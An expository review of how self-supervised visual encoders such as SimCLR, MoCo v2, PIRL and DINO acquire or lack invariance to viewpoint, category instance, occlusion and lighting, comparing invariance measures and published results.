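# Viewpoint, instance and position invariance in self-supervised visual encoders

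## What contrastive training does and what invariance means

A visual encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs use to classify the image, find similar ones or guide a robot. Self-supervised encoders learn to do this without human labels. Many train on pairs of pictures made by cropping, flipping and recolouring a single photograph, and learn to give both pictures nearly the same representation. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, reported that such encoders handle partly hidden objects better than networks trained on labels, but handle new viewpoints and different members of the same category worse. Why this happens, and how much it matters, is still unsettled.

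Four photographs can illustrate changes in viewpoint, instance and position. The first shows a wooden chair from the front, in the middle of the frame. The second shows the same chair from the floor, with the camera pointing up, so that the seat hides most of the back. In the third, a plastic office chair stands where the wooden one stood. The fourth shows the wooden chair from the front again, but in the bottom left corner of the frame.

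A program that only has to label the object "chair" should get nearly the same representation for all four photographs. A program that looks for one owner's wooden chair needs a different representation for the office chair but not for the view from below. A robot arm about to lift the chair needs its position and orientation, so an encoder that ignored both would discard information the arm needs. How an encoder should represent the four photographs therefore depends on the task, and much of the disagreement comes from this.

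### Encoders, and two ways of testing them

Two encoder designs recur in this literature. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 24 million adjustable weights, outputs 2,048 numbers per image. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and outputs one list of numbers for each patch and another for the whole image, called the class token.

The usual test of a trained encoder is the linear probe. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) froze the encoder and trained a single linear layer on its representations of labelled ImageNet photographs (about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories) to predict each photograph's category. Because this layer can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, a high score means that flat boundaries can already separate the categories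 there.

The alternative is fine-tuning, where training on the new task also changes the encoder's weights. This usually raises the score but makes it harder to interpret. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SimCLR, gives a clear example. On a dataset of car models, a linear probe reached 60.0% on the self-supervised SimCLR encoder and 68.8% on a supervised one. After fine-tuning, the scores were 92.1% and 91.4%, but a network that started from random weights reached 91.3%, so the fine-tuned score on that dataset gives almost no information about what either encoder had learned beforehand.

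### One training step

SimCLR is the simplest contrastive method, so we use it here to illustrate a training step. By default, the program takes a batch of 4,096 photographs and makes two copies of each with random alterations, called augmentations, for a total of 8,192 images. Two copies of the same photograph form a positive pair, and for either copy the remaining 8,190 images count as negatives. If the photograph shows a chair, the negatives include copies of any other chair photographs in the batch. Researchers call this scheme instance discrimination because it treats each photograph as its own class.

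Each picture goes through the encoder, which gives a representation $h$. A small extra network, the projection head, then maps $h$ to a shorter list $z$ of 128 numbers. The program compares two such lists by cosine similarity, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

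$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over every other picture in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. He and colleagues read an expression of this form as a classifier that has to pick the one true match out of a line-up. If all candidates look equally similar, the fraction is 1/8,191 and the loss about 9.0. As the partner pulls ahead of the rest, the loss falls towards zero. The program averages the loss over all positive pairs, in both orders, adjusts the weights of encoder and head to lower it, and draws the next batch.

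The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.8 and a negative has 0.6. At $\tau = 0.1$ the partner outweighs that negative by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4; at $\tau = 0.5$ the factor is about 1.5. A low temperature also makes the loss push away mainly the negatives most similar to the current image. In SimCLR's comparison of four temperatures, 0.1 gave the best linear-probe accuracy.

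Purushwalkam and Gupta print the formula without the logarithm. This must be a slip, since their pseudocode calls a cross-entropy loss, which contains the logarithm. If $p$ is the fraction, the pull on a positive pair is proportional to $1-p$ with the logarithm and to $p(1-p)$ without it. For a pair that the network gets badly wrong, with $p$ near 1/8,191, dropping the logarithm would make the pull about 8,000 times weaker.

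After training, later tasks discard the projection head and use $h$. The loss acts on $z$, the head's output, so $h$ may be less invariant than $z$. Chen and colleagues added quarter-turn rotations to the training and then trained a small network to identify which of the four rotations a picture had undergone. Its accuracy was 67.6% from $h$ and 25.6% from $z$, where guessing gives 25%. Almost all information about orientation was therefore lost in $z$, but much of it remained in $h$, so we can't safely infer from the training objective alone that a property is missing from the representation.

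### What the augmentations change

Purushwalkam and Gupta list the alterations that most of the successful methods had used by 2020:

- cropping a region that covers between 20% and 100% of the image's area
- flipping the image horizontally
- jittering its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue
- converting it to greyscale
- blurring it slightly

The settings vary from method to method. SimCLR, for instance, uses crops as small as 8% of the image area and blurs half of the pictures. Cropping and recolouring matter most, and they have to be combined. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a distribution of colours, so without colour distortion a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. Contrastive training depends on its augmentations in a way that training on labels does not. With stronger colour distortion, SimCLR's probe accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%,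 while a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

Applied to the four photographs, a crop can cut off part of the chair, and it shifts the rest within the frame. Flipping a photograph of a symmetrical chair seen from the left gives roughly the view from the right. But no transformation on the list produces a view from floor level or replaces the wooden chair with the office chair.

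### Invariance and equivariance

Purushwalkam and Gupta define invariance in one line. An encoder $h$ is invariant to a change $t$ if

$$h(t(x)) = h(x)$$

for every image $x$. To decide which changes ought to have this property, they bring in the task. Let $Y(x)$ be the correct label of image $x$. An ideal encoder would be invariant to every change that leaves the label alone: if $Y(t(x)) = Y(x)$, then $h(t(x)) = h(x)$. Where the label is "chair", that covers viewpoint, lighting, occlusion and the choice of chair. Where it is "the owner's chair", the last of these drops out.

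An encoder that gave the same output for every image would satisfy this definition perfectly but be useless, so invariance is valuable only if the encoder can also tell different things apart. Exact equality rarely holds in practice, so researchers measure whether the representation changes only a little. The notation also treats every transformation as a function of the image, which is true of a crop but not of a new viewpoint, because a photograph of a chair from the front does not contain the underside of the seat. Tests of viewpoint invariance therefore need real or rendered pictures of the same object from several angles.

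Four invariances come up throughout:

- *Viewpoint invariance*: the representation stays the same when the camera sees the object from another angle. (The object's orientation relative to the camera is its pose.) The 2020 tests used photographs of 1,000 objects on a turntable.
- *Category-instance invariance*: it stays the same when another member of the category takes the object's place. Here the tests compared different objects of one category in the same pose.
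- *Occlusion invariance*: it stays the same when something hides part of the object. The material was video with a recorded degree of occlusion for each frame.
- *Position invariance*: it stays the same wherever in the frame the object lies. The 2020 tests did not cover this one.

Equivariance is the main alternative to invariance. An equivariant representation changes predictably with the input: $h(t(x)) = M_t(h(x))$, where the rule $M_t$ depends on the change $t$ but not on the image $x$. If turning the chair by 30 degrees always changed its representation by the same rule, a later program could recover the rotation. Invariance is the special case in which $M_t$ does nothing. An encoder can also be neither invariant nor equivariant, if its representation changes with the viewpoint but follows no rule that holds across objects.

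In *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations*, Misra and van der Maaten call representations "covariant" if they change with the transformation applied to the image. They acknowledge that covariant representations help predict 3D correspondences, but argue that invariant ones are better for most recognition tasks.

### The models

MoCo, from He and colleagues, uses the same kind of loss as SimCLR but takes its negatives from a queue of representations from earlier batches, so it can use many negatives without a very large batch. A second encoder, a slow-moving average of the one being trained, computes the queue's entries and keeps them comparable. *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020) added SimCLR's projection head and blur augmentation to make MoCo v2, the version used in the 2020 invariance tests. PIRL, from Misra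 and van der Maaten, pairs an image with a jigsaw of its shuffled patches and draws its negatives from a stored bank of representations.

DINO also starts from several crops of one photograph, but Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained it by self-distillation. A "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's own. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. Because DINO uses no explicit negatives, the encoder could collapse, giving the same output for every image. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that squared-error matching of pairs, without negatives or any other safeguard, reaches its minimum when the encoder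 collapses. DINO avoids collapse by centring the teacher's output, which stops any one component from dominating, and sharpening it, which stops it from going flat.

iBOT adds a task at the level of patches: the student receives an image with some patches masked and must match the teacher's output for them. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, combined the DINO and iBOT losses and trained a model of 1.1 billion weights on 142 million selected images. With DINOv3, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, went up to 6.7 billion weights and a training mix whose largest curated part holds about 1.7 billion images. They also added a term that keeps the similarities between patches from degrading over a long run.

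Masked autoencoders learn to fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden images, without using pairs. According to Oquab and colleagues, their representations need fine-tuning before they work well. CLIP uses a contrastive loss in which each positive pair is an image and its caption. Supervised networks, the usual baseline, learn to predict human labels, so any two photographs labelled "chair" share a target however else they differ.

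MoCo, PIRL, SimCLR and CLIP are strictly contrastive, meaning that they push explicit negatives apart, though CLIP is not self-supervised in the narrow sense because people wrote the captions. The DINO line is not contrastive. Caron and colleagues say so, and reviews such as *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) and *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) agree. Like the contrastive methods, DINO takes its matched views from one photograph, which is the feature that matters most here.

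### Three views of the gaps

Some researchers hold that an encoder becomes invariant only to what differs within its positive pairs, so training on crops of a single photograph will leave it weak on new viewpoints and new members of a category. Others hold that ordinary image augmentation is enough, given a large enough network and enough varied images, even without pairs that show an object from different viewpoints. A third view is that full viewpoint invariance is the wrong target, because an encoder should keep viewpoint information in a form that later tasks can use.

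## The view that encoders learn only what their training pairs vary

By the end of 2019, contrastive encoders performed well, but nobody had established why. Kaiming He and colleagues reported that MoCo could outperform supervised pretraining on seven detection and segmentation tasks, and suggested that the gap between the two had largely closed in many areas of vision. MoCo was trained only to match altered copies of the same photograph, a task with no obvious link to recognising objects such as chairs or dogs. Purushwalkam and Gupta tried to explain its success by measuring which invariances this training produces. Their paper is the main source for the view that an encoder learns to ignore a difference only if that difference occurs within its positive pairs.

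The argument starts from the loss, which rewards the encoder for ignoring whatever differs between the members of a positive pair. It offers no such reward for ignoring a difference that never occurs within a pair. It may even penalise it: two photographs of one chair, from the front and from the floor, count as negatives for each other, and an encoder that registers the camera angle can use it to tell them apart. (The same goes for photographs of two different chairs.)

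The augmentations determine what differs within a pair. A random crop leaves out part of the photograph, so one copy may show a whole chair and the other only its back and an armrest, as if a table hid the rest. PIRL goes further and cuts a crop into a three-by-three grid of patches. Training on such pairs should make an encoder tolerant of occlusion. But no augmentation adds the unseen side of the chair or another chair. Both images in a pair show the same object from the same camera position, however many pairs the program draws and however heavily it distorts them.

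Human labels supply the missing links between photographs of chairs by giving them all the same target. Supervised networks usually train on random crops too, but a NeurIPS reviewer of Purushwalkam and Gupta's paper pointed out that a supervised objective, unlike a contrastive one, doesn't require the crops of a photograph to cluster together.

If this argument is right, contrastive encoders should do better than supervised ones on occlusion and worse on viewpoint and category instance. They should also do worse on changes in lighting direction, which no augmentation produces. By the same reasoning, Purushwalkam and Gupta proposed training on pairs of frames from a video as a remedy. To test the prediction, they needed a score for each invariance.

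### How the Representation Invariance Score works

They adapted a measure that Goodfellow, Le and colleagues devised in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009) for the much smaller networks of that time. It treats each unit, meaning each number in the representation, as a detector for some feature. A good detector keeps responding to its feature when the input changes in irrelevant ways, and doesn't respond when the feature is absent. The measure checks both, so a unit can't score well by always responding.

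The first step decides when a unit responds, or "fires". Unit $i$ fires on image $x$ if

$$s_i h_i(x) > t_i$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the unit's value and $t_i$ a threshold. The sign $s_i$ is 1 or −1, because a unit may signal its feature with low values as easily as with high ones, and the measure uses whichever sign gives the better score.

The global firing rate $G(i)$ is the share of all test images on which unit $i$ fires. Purushwalkam and Gupta set the threshold $t_i$ so that $G(i) = 1/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes. If the classes are equally common, each unit then fires on as many images as one class contains, so a perfect chair detector would fire on every chair image and no others.

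Next comes the local firing rate. A local trajectory $T(z)$ is a set of images that differ from a reference image $z$ only in the property under test, such as twenty photographs of one chair from twenty angles. Let $r_i(z)$ be the share of the images in this trajectory on which unit $i$ fires. The local firing rate for a class $y$ is the average of these shares over the $n_y$ images of the class:

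$$L_y(i) = \frac{1}{n_y} \sum_{z:\,Y(z)=y} r_i(z)$$

Dividing this by the global rate gives the unit's invariance for that class, $I_y(i) = L_y(i)/G(i)$. The program then selects the $K$ units with the highest ratios for each class, averages their ratios, and averages the results over all classes. The Top-K Representation Invariance Score (RIS) is this final average as a percentage of the highest possible value, which a representation would reach if every selected unit fired on every image of its class.

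Suppose the test set has 80 photographs, 20 each of a chair, a table, a lamp and a sofa. With four equally common classes, $G = 0.25$, so each unit fires on 20 of the 80. One unit fires on 18 of the 20 views of the chair and on two views of the sofa. Its local firing rate for chairs is $L = 18/20 = 0.9$, and its ratio is $0.9/0.25 = 3.6$. The best possible ratio is $1/0.25 = 4$, so the unit scores 90%. A unit that fired on 20 photographs at random would fire on about five views of the chair, for a ratio of 1 and a score of 25%.

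When all classes are equally common, $G$ cancels out and the percentage is $L$. $G$ matters more when some classes are rarer than others, because the threshold $G_y(i)$ is then the share of images that belong to class $y$. A class that makes up a tenth of the images has a maximum ratio of 10, and one that makes up half has a maximum of 2, so the rarer class weighs more in the average.

Purushwalkam and Gupta list their changes to the 2009 measure in their supplement. Goodfellow and colleagues set $G$ to 0.01 for every unit, so that each fires on 1% of the inputs. If chairs made up a quarter of the images, such a unit could fire on at most 4% of them, and even a flawless chair detector would score poorly. The 2009 measure also pools all inputs when it computes the local rate, and it averages the best-scoring proportion of units in the whole layer. The RIS computes the rate and picks the units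 separately for each class, so a unit that responds only to chairs can count for chairs even if it is useless for lamps. The formulas also show that the 2009 version transforms only the inputs that excite a unit almost as strongly as possible, while the RIS averages over all images of the class.

Because of these changes, the RIS measures invariance and discrimination together, as its inventors intended. The unit in the example lost 10% because it missed two views of the chair and fired on the sofa instead. Since the number of firings is fixed, a unit that misses a view of its target must fire on something else. A lower viewpoint score can therefore mean that an encoder stops recognizing an object as it turns or that it confuses the object with others, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

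### Supervised and contrastive encoders compared

Purushwalkam and Gupta compared a supervised ResNet-50 with MoCo v2 and PIRL, all trained on ImageNet. They tested the encoders on images from three collections. GOT-10K is a set of object-tracking videos in which each frame is labelled with a box around the object and one of eight levels of occlusion. They cropped the frames to the boxes and took one image per level from each video. PASCAL3D+ has photographs of objects in 12 categories, annotated with the angle of view. They used images of one category from different angles to test invariance to instance and viewpoint together, and images of one category from the same angle to test invariance to instance alone. ALOI, the turntable collection, varies viewpoint, direction of light and colour of light one at a time.

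The table gives the scores for the ten best units per class, in percent.

| What changes | Test images | Supervised | MoCo v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | GOT-10K | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | ALOI | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of light | ALOI | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of light | ALOI | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Category instance | PASCAL3D+ | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |
| Instance and viewpoint | PASCAL3D+ | 70.2 | 67.4 | 57.0 |

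As predicted, both contrastive encoders beat the supervised one only on occlusion. A general difference in quality can't explain this, since a network that was worse overall would be worse on occlusion too. Each difference has the same sign if the score uses the best 25 units per class instead of the best ten.

The sizes of the gaps are less consistent. MoCo v2 leads by 3.3 points on occlusion and trails by 4.4 on viewpoint and 3.6 on category instance. PIRL leads by 3.6 on occlusion and trails by 3.7 on viewpoint and 13.1 on category instance. Purushwalkam and Gupta call the contrastive encoders "inferior" on viewpoint and "significantly inferior" on instance. That description fits PIRL, but MoCo v2 trails by more on viewpoint than on instance, and its instance gap is about as large as its lead on occlusion.

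PIRL's instance score is also a problem for the explanation. Neither PIRL nor MoCo v2 ever pairs two different chairs, so the content of the pairs can't account for the 9.5-point gap between their scores. PIRL is the weaker classifier, with a linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet of 63.6% against 67.5% for MoCo v2. Since the RIS also depends on how well units separate categories, part of PIRL's deficit may reflect weaker classification rather than less invariance.

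We should compare scores only within a row. Varying instance and viewpoint together is a bigger change than varying the instance alone, yet all three encoders score higher on it. The trajectories must differ in difficulty for some other reason, such as which images share an angle. So the much lower scores for instance than for viewpoint don't show that a new chair is harder for encoders than a new angle.

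If the viewpoint score is read as the share of an object's views on which its best units fire, the 4.4-point gap means that the supervised encoder misses 10.5% of views and MoCo v2 misses 14.9%, or two-fifths more. For category instance, MoCo v2 misses only about a tenth more than the supervised encoder. The viewpoint gap grows to 7.5 points with the best 25 units, so the supervised encoder seems to have more units that tolerate changes in viewpoint. However, the paper gives one value per encoder and no spread over training runs, and another measure gives a conflicting result on the same ALOI photographs.

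MoCo v2's score of 85.2% fits poorly with a strict version of the view. MoCo v2 never trained on a pair with two viewpoints, yet its best units recognise most views of most objects. If each of the 1,000 ALOI objects counts as a class, a unit that fired at random would score about 0.1%. Some of this invariance may not depend on training, because neighbouring views on a turntable look alike. An untrained network would have shown how much, but the comparison doesn't include one. The scores support only a weaker claim, that an encoder becomes *less* invariant to differences that its pairs leave out.

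### Crops that show different objects

An encoder that learns to ignore whatever differs within a pair should also learn to ignore differences that matter. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show the couch and another the refrigerator. The loss then pulls their representations together, even though a classifier needs to distinguish them. Purushwalkam and Gupta suggested that contrastive encoders avoid this problem because they train on ImageNet, where a photograph usually shows one object near the centre, so two crops tend to show parts of the same object.

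In their preprint, Purushwalkam and Gupta offered a second possible explanation, that current networks did well because they lacked the capacity to fit such a faulty objective. A reviewer objected that larger networks should then do worse, but SimCLR improves with network size. The published version still mentions this explanation in the introduction but tests only the one based on the dataset.

For that test they trained MoCo v2 three times on roughly the same number of images. The first run used 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, the second used 118,000 single objects cropped from COCO photographs along their annotated boxes, and the third used a random tenth of ImageNet. They tested all three encoders on Pascal VOC, which also contains everyday scenes, once with whole photographs and once with single objects cropped out. The Pascal scores are mean average precision, which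 measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain a category above those that don't. The ImageNet scores are accuracy.

| Training images | Whole Pascal images | Cut-out Pascal objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
| COCO cut-out objects | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

The encoder trained on cut-out objects beat the one trained on whole scenes by 3.4 points when both were tested on cut-out objects. Purushwalkam and Gupta concluded that aggressive cropping harms object discrimination unless each training image centres on one object. On whole photographs, the scene-trained encoder won by 4.8 points. They attributed this to context, since a classifier can score well on scenes by learning that couches and televisions appear together, without telling them apart. They also noted that cut-out objects contain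 far fewer pixels and less variety than whole photographs.

The second reviewer gave a simpler explanation. Each encoder did best on the kind of image it was trained on, which is expected with any training method. If cropping scenes damaged the representation, the reviewer argued, the encoder trained on cut-out objects should have done best on both tests.

In reply, Purushwalkam and Gupta compared the encoders on the Pascal test photographs that contain either a table or a chair but not both. These are whole scenes, so a match between training and test images would favour the encoder trained on scenes. But tables and chairs often appear together, so its training would often have paired them as positives. The encoder trained on cut-out objects scored higher, with 74.9 against 73.6. The reviewer accepted this and raised the paper's score from 4 to 7. The result counts against a pure matching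 effect, but the margin is 1.3 points on one pair of categories, again without a spread over training runs. It shows that the damage can occur and suggests that it is small.

The results for the full ImageNet encoders in the same experiment are another reason for doubt. On cut-out Pascal objects, MoCo v2 scored 90.0 and the supervised encoder 90.1, so MoCo v2's lower viewpoint and instance scores made almost no difference there. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the supervised encoder led by nine points, 76.5% to 67.5%.

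A year later, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021) tested the object-centric argument directly in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*. They trained one MoCo v2 encoder on 118,000 ImageNet images, which average 1.7 objects each, and another on 118,000 COCO images, which average 7.3. In linear probes, the encoder whose training images resembled the test images again did better. The ImageNet encoder led by 6.3 points on photographs of pets, and the COCO encoder led by 5.1 on whole Pascal photographs. After fine-tuning, the COCO encoder matched or slightly outperformed the ImageNet encoder. Both scored 53.0 on Pascal object detection, and the COCO encoder scored 39.3 against 37.7 on segmenting indoor scenes.

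Van Gansbeke and colleagues also checked how often the couch-and-refrigerator case arises. With the usual crops, which cover at least a fifth of the photograph, two crops almost always overlap. When the researchers forced the overlap below a set limit, the training loss rose, but performance on later tasks stayed about the same. They reasoned that two patches of one photograph have a lot in common even without overlap, including the camera viewpoint, colours and shapes.

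This considerably weakens the argument about scenes. The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence than the rest, since fine-tuning can repair a representation, but the overlap measurements show that the most harmful pairs are rare. The main argument still holds. Purushwalkam and Gupta complained that two crops share a camera viewpoint, and Van Gansbeke and colleagues use the same fact to explain why cropping works.

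Some later evidence still suggests that pulling the representations of two distinct crops together can harm an encoder. *LeOCLR* (2024) introduced a training method that avoids doing this. After training from scratch on COCO and fine-tuning for object detection, it reached an average precision of 39.1, against 37.6 for MoCo v2. The gain is consistent with such harm, but the comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mismatched crops.

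The same reasoning applies within a single object. One crop may show a dog's head and another its tail, so a contrastive encoder should be bad at telling parts apart. In their response to reviewers, Purushwalkam and Gupta reported that MoCo v2 scored 51.9 on classifying the parts of dogs, against 69.1 for the supervised encoder. Their published supplement uses a different task, in which a small network marks out an object's parts pixel by pixel from the encoder's representation. On this task, MoCo v2's accuracy was 44.4% for dogs, against 45.1% for the supervised encoder, and its average over twelve categories was 49.7%, against 51.5%. MoCo v2 was slightly better for people. Both tests favour the supervised encoder overall, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

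### Colour of light and firing rates

The colour results also puzzled the second reviewer. MoCo v2 trains on pairs with heavily altered colours, so by the paper's logic it should tolerate coloured light better than a supervised network. Instead, it scored slightly lower, by 0.2 points with the best ten units and 2.3 points with the best 25.

Purushwalkam and Gupta answered that the two kinds of colour change have little in common. The lamps in ALOI range only from 2,175 to 3,075 kelvin, roughly from deep orange to warm white, and ImageNet photographs already contain such variation. The colour augmentation produces arbitrary shifts that no lamp would cause. The reviewer found this convincing, and it is plausible. But if it is right, an artificial change in the training pairs doesn't guarantee invariance to the natural change it resembles. The claim that crops resemble real occlusion closely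 enough then needs separate evidence, which comes mainly from the occlusion scores. The photographs themselves may also teach an invariance that the augmentations don't.

A third reviewer doubted the measure because invariance ought to mean that the whole representation stays similar, while the RIS only counts which units pass a threshold. Two quite different representations could make the same units fire. The authors replied that they intended this, because a classifier that uses the representation will usually apply some threshold of its own. That defence is fair if the task is to name the object, but it wouldn't apply to a robot that compares representations by distance. The RIS also looks at units one at a time, whereas a linear probe combines them all, so category information spread thinly over many units would help the probe and leave the RIS unchanged.

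The third reviewer raised the score to 6, remarking that the measure had its caveats but seemed standard in the field. That overstated how widely it was used. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), knew of only one later study that had used the measure of Goodfellow and colleagues. At least one more had used it, besides the 2020 paper. *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) used it to test how well networks tolerate changes of size, and averaged the best 20% of units.

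Quiroga and colleagues saw no justification for the 2009 measure's firing rate of 1%, no method for choosing how many top units to keep, and limited value in applying the idea of "firing" to modern networks. The RIS addresses the first complaint by taking the firing rate from the class frequencies, but the second still applies. If the score uses the ten best of a ResNet-50's 2,048 units, it uses less than 0.5% of the representation for any one class, compared with 20% in the 2014 study. Reporting scores for both ten and 25 units helps a little.

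The meta-review of Purushwalkam and Gupta judged that the response had dealt with the concerns about interpretation, and recommended acceptance.

### Where invariance comes from

A later study looked for the source of invariance more generally. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, asked whether a network gets its invariances from its design, its augmentations or its training photographs. They used a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet labels. For each image $x$ and transformation $T$ they computed

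$$\mathrm{Inv} = \frac{b - d(f(x), f(T(x)))}{b}$$

where $f$ is the representation, $d$ the cosine distance (small for similar representations) and $b$ the typical distance between one image and a transformed version of another. A value of 1 means full invariance. At 0, transforming an image moves its representation as far as swapping it for a different photograph.

They compared untrained networks with networks trained with and without the standard crops and flips. Training made the networks more invariant to shifts in position and to changes in appearance such as brightness, even without augmentation. The augmentations added a little invariance to shifts and hardly any to changes in size, although random crops raised the ResNet's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%. Training made the networks less invariant to rotation and shear.

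To explain this, Bouchacourt and colleagues looked at which changes occur among photographs with the same label. They took two photographs from a class, transformed one of them, and checked whether their representations became more similar. If brightening one picture of a dog brings it closer to another, then brightness probably varies among pictures of dogs. For 78% of the classes, the transformation that increased similarity most changed appearance, and for the rest it changed geometry. Training had generally made the networks more invariant to the transformations that increased similarity most within classes. Rotation increased similarity for velvet and wool, which have no natural way up, but for few other classes.

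This supports the principle behind the 2020 argument. In supervised training, photographs that share a label act as the positive pair, and the networks became invariant to what varied among them. This also helps explain why the augmentations contributed so little. Labels already link thousands of different photographs, so a crop adds little, whereas in contrastive training the augmentations are the only link. But the support is indirect, because none of these networks was trained contrastively and none of the transformations was a change of viewpoint.

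Networks trained with crops and flips also reacted less to transformations that were not part of their training. This goes against a strict reading of the view, since learning to ignore one change can evidently make a network less sensitive to others.

The 2020 paper itself contains similar evidence. Purushwalkam and Gupta also reported invariance scores for the MoCo v2 encoder trained on a tenth of ImageNet. It made its positive pairs with the same augmentations as the full version, so its pairs differed in the same kinds of ways. Yet the full version scored higher on category instance (62.5 against 46.2) and viewpoint (85.2 against 80.4). The two scored almost the same on occlusion, which the crops do imitate (84.2 against 84.0). Training on ten times as many photographs closed about four-fifths of the gap to the supervised encoder on category instance and half of it on viewpoint, although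 no pair showed a second object or a second view.

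## The view that image augmentation and scale are enough

MoCo v2 improved with more photographs, so the 2020 gaps may not mean that an encoder needs pairs showing two viewpoints. This view assumes that invariance to artificial changes, such as crops, carries over to related real ones, such as rotation of the object. It also assumes that a large and varied collection of photographs supplies whatever the augmentations leave out.

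### Three encoders with different augmentations

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021), Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales tested the first claim. They trained MoCo v2 three times on ImageNet, changing only the augmentations. The Default model used the standard set, the Spatial model used only crops and flips, and the Appearance model used only colour jitter, greyscale and blur. Both copies of a photograph therefore showed the same central region in the Appearance model's training. They also compared these models with a supervised network and one with random weights, which the 2020 study had lacked.

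Their two measures take in the whole representation rather than its best units. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the representations of an image $x$ and its altered version $t(x)$:

$$d = \sqrt{(f(x)-f(t(x)))\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-f(t(x)))^{\top}}$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of its representations, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. The $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a shift count for more in a dimension that usually varies little. A distance of 0 means full invariance. The second measure subtracts the average representation, rescales by the same covariance and takes the cosine similarity, so 1 means full invariance.

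Ericsson and colleagues first applied 18 artificial alterations to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured invariance by cosine similarity. The Spatial model was the most invariant of the three to all eight geometric alterations, and the Appearance model was the most invariant to nine of the ten that changed colour, tone or sharpness. Several of these alterations were not used in training. One was rotation through the full circle, on which the Spatial model scored 0.70, the Default model 0.45, the Appearance model 0.09 and the untrained network 0.07. Training the Spatial model to match crops and flips had evidently made it considerably more invariant to rotation as well.

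Training on an alteration can make a model more invariant to it but still leave it far from invariant. The Spatial model, which was trained on crops, scored only 0.25 on crops between a quarter and three quarters of the photograph's width and height. Many of these were smaller than the training crops, which covered at least a fifth of the photograph's area.

### From artificial to real changes

The next test used real photographs. COIL-100 shows 100 objects against a black background, each rotated in five-degree steps. ALOT resembles ALOI but has 250 textures instead of objects. Two other collections vary exposure and blur. Since none of these photographs is the unaltered original, Ericsson and colleagues compared all pairs of images of the same object or scene and averaged the results. In COIL-100, about half of the pairs are more than 90 degrees apart, so a high average can't come from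 neighbouring views alone.

The table gives the cosine similarities.

| What changes | Collection | Untrained | Supervised | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and scale | COIL-100 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Viewpoint | ALOI | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Viewpoint | ALOT | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Direction of light | ALOI | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
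| Colour of light | ALOT | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Exposure | ExposureErrors | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The Spatial model ranks first on all three viewpoint rows. The Default model, which is ordinary MoCo v2, beats the supervised network on all three, including ALOI, where the supervised network ranked higher by the 2020 score.

The Spatial model's lead probably overstates the benefit of cropping. Without colour distortion, a network can match two crops by their colours, and an object rotating on a turntable mostly keeps its colours. Comparing the Default and Appearance models is fairer, because both were trained with colour distortion and they differ only in the crops and flips. Adding crops and flips raised the similarity from 0.64 to 0.77 on ALOI, from 0.54 to 0.75 on COIL-100 and from 0.32 to 0.70 on ALOT. This is good evidence that artificial spatial changes make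 an encoder more tolerant of real changes in viewpoint.

It is less obvious why training on augmented images should make an encoder invariant to viewpoint. When a chair turns a little, some parts disappear from view, others appear, and the rest shift and change apparent size. A crop also removes some parts and moves and enlarges the rest. The usual random crop changes the image's proportions too, which squeezes an object somewhat as a turn foreshortens it. An encoder that can recognise a chair from whichever parts are left should therefore cope with moderate turns. The argument is weaker when two views share fewer parts, and it hardly applies to views of a chair from the front and from directly below.

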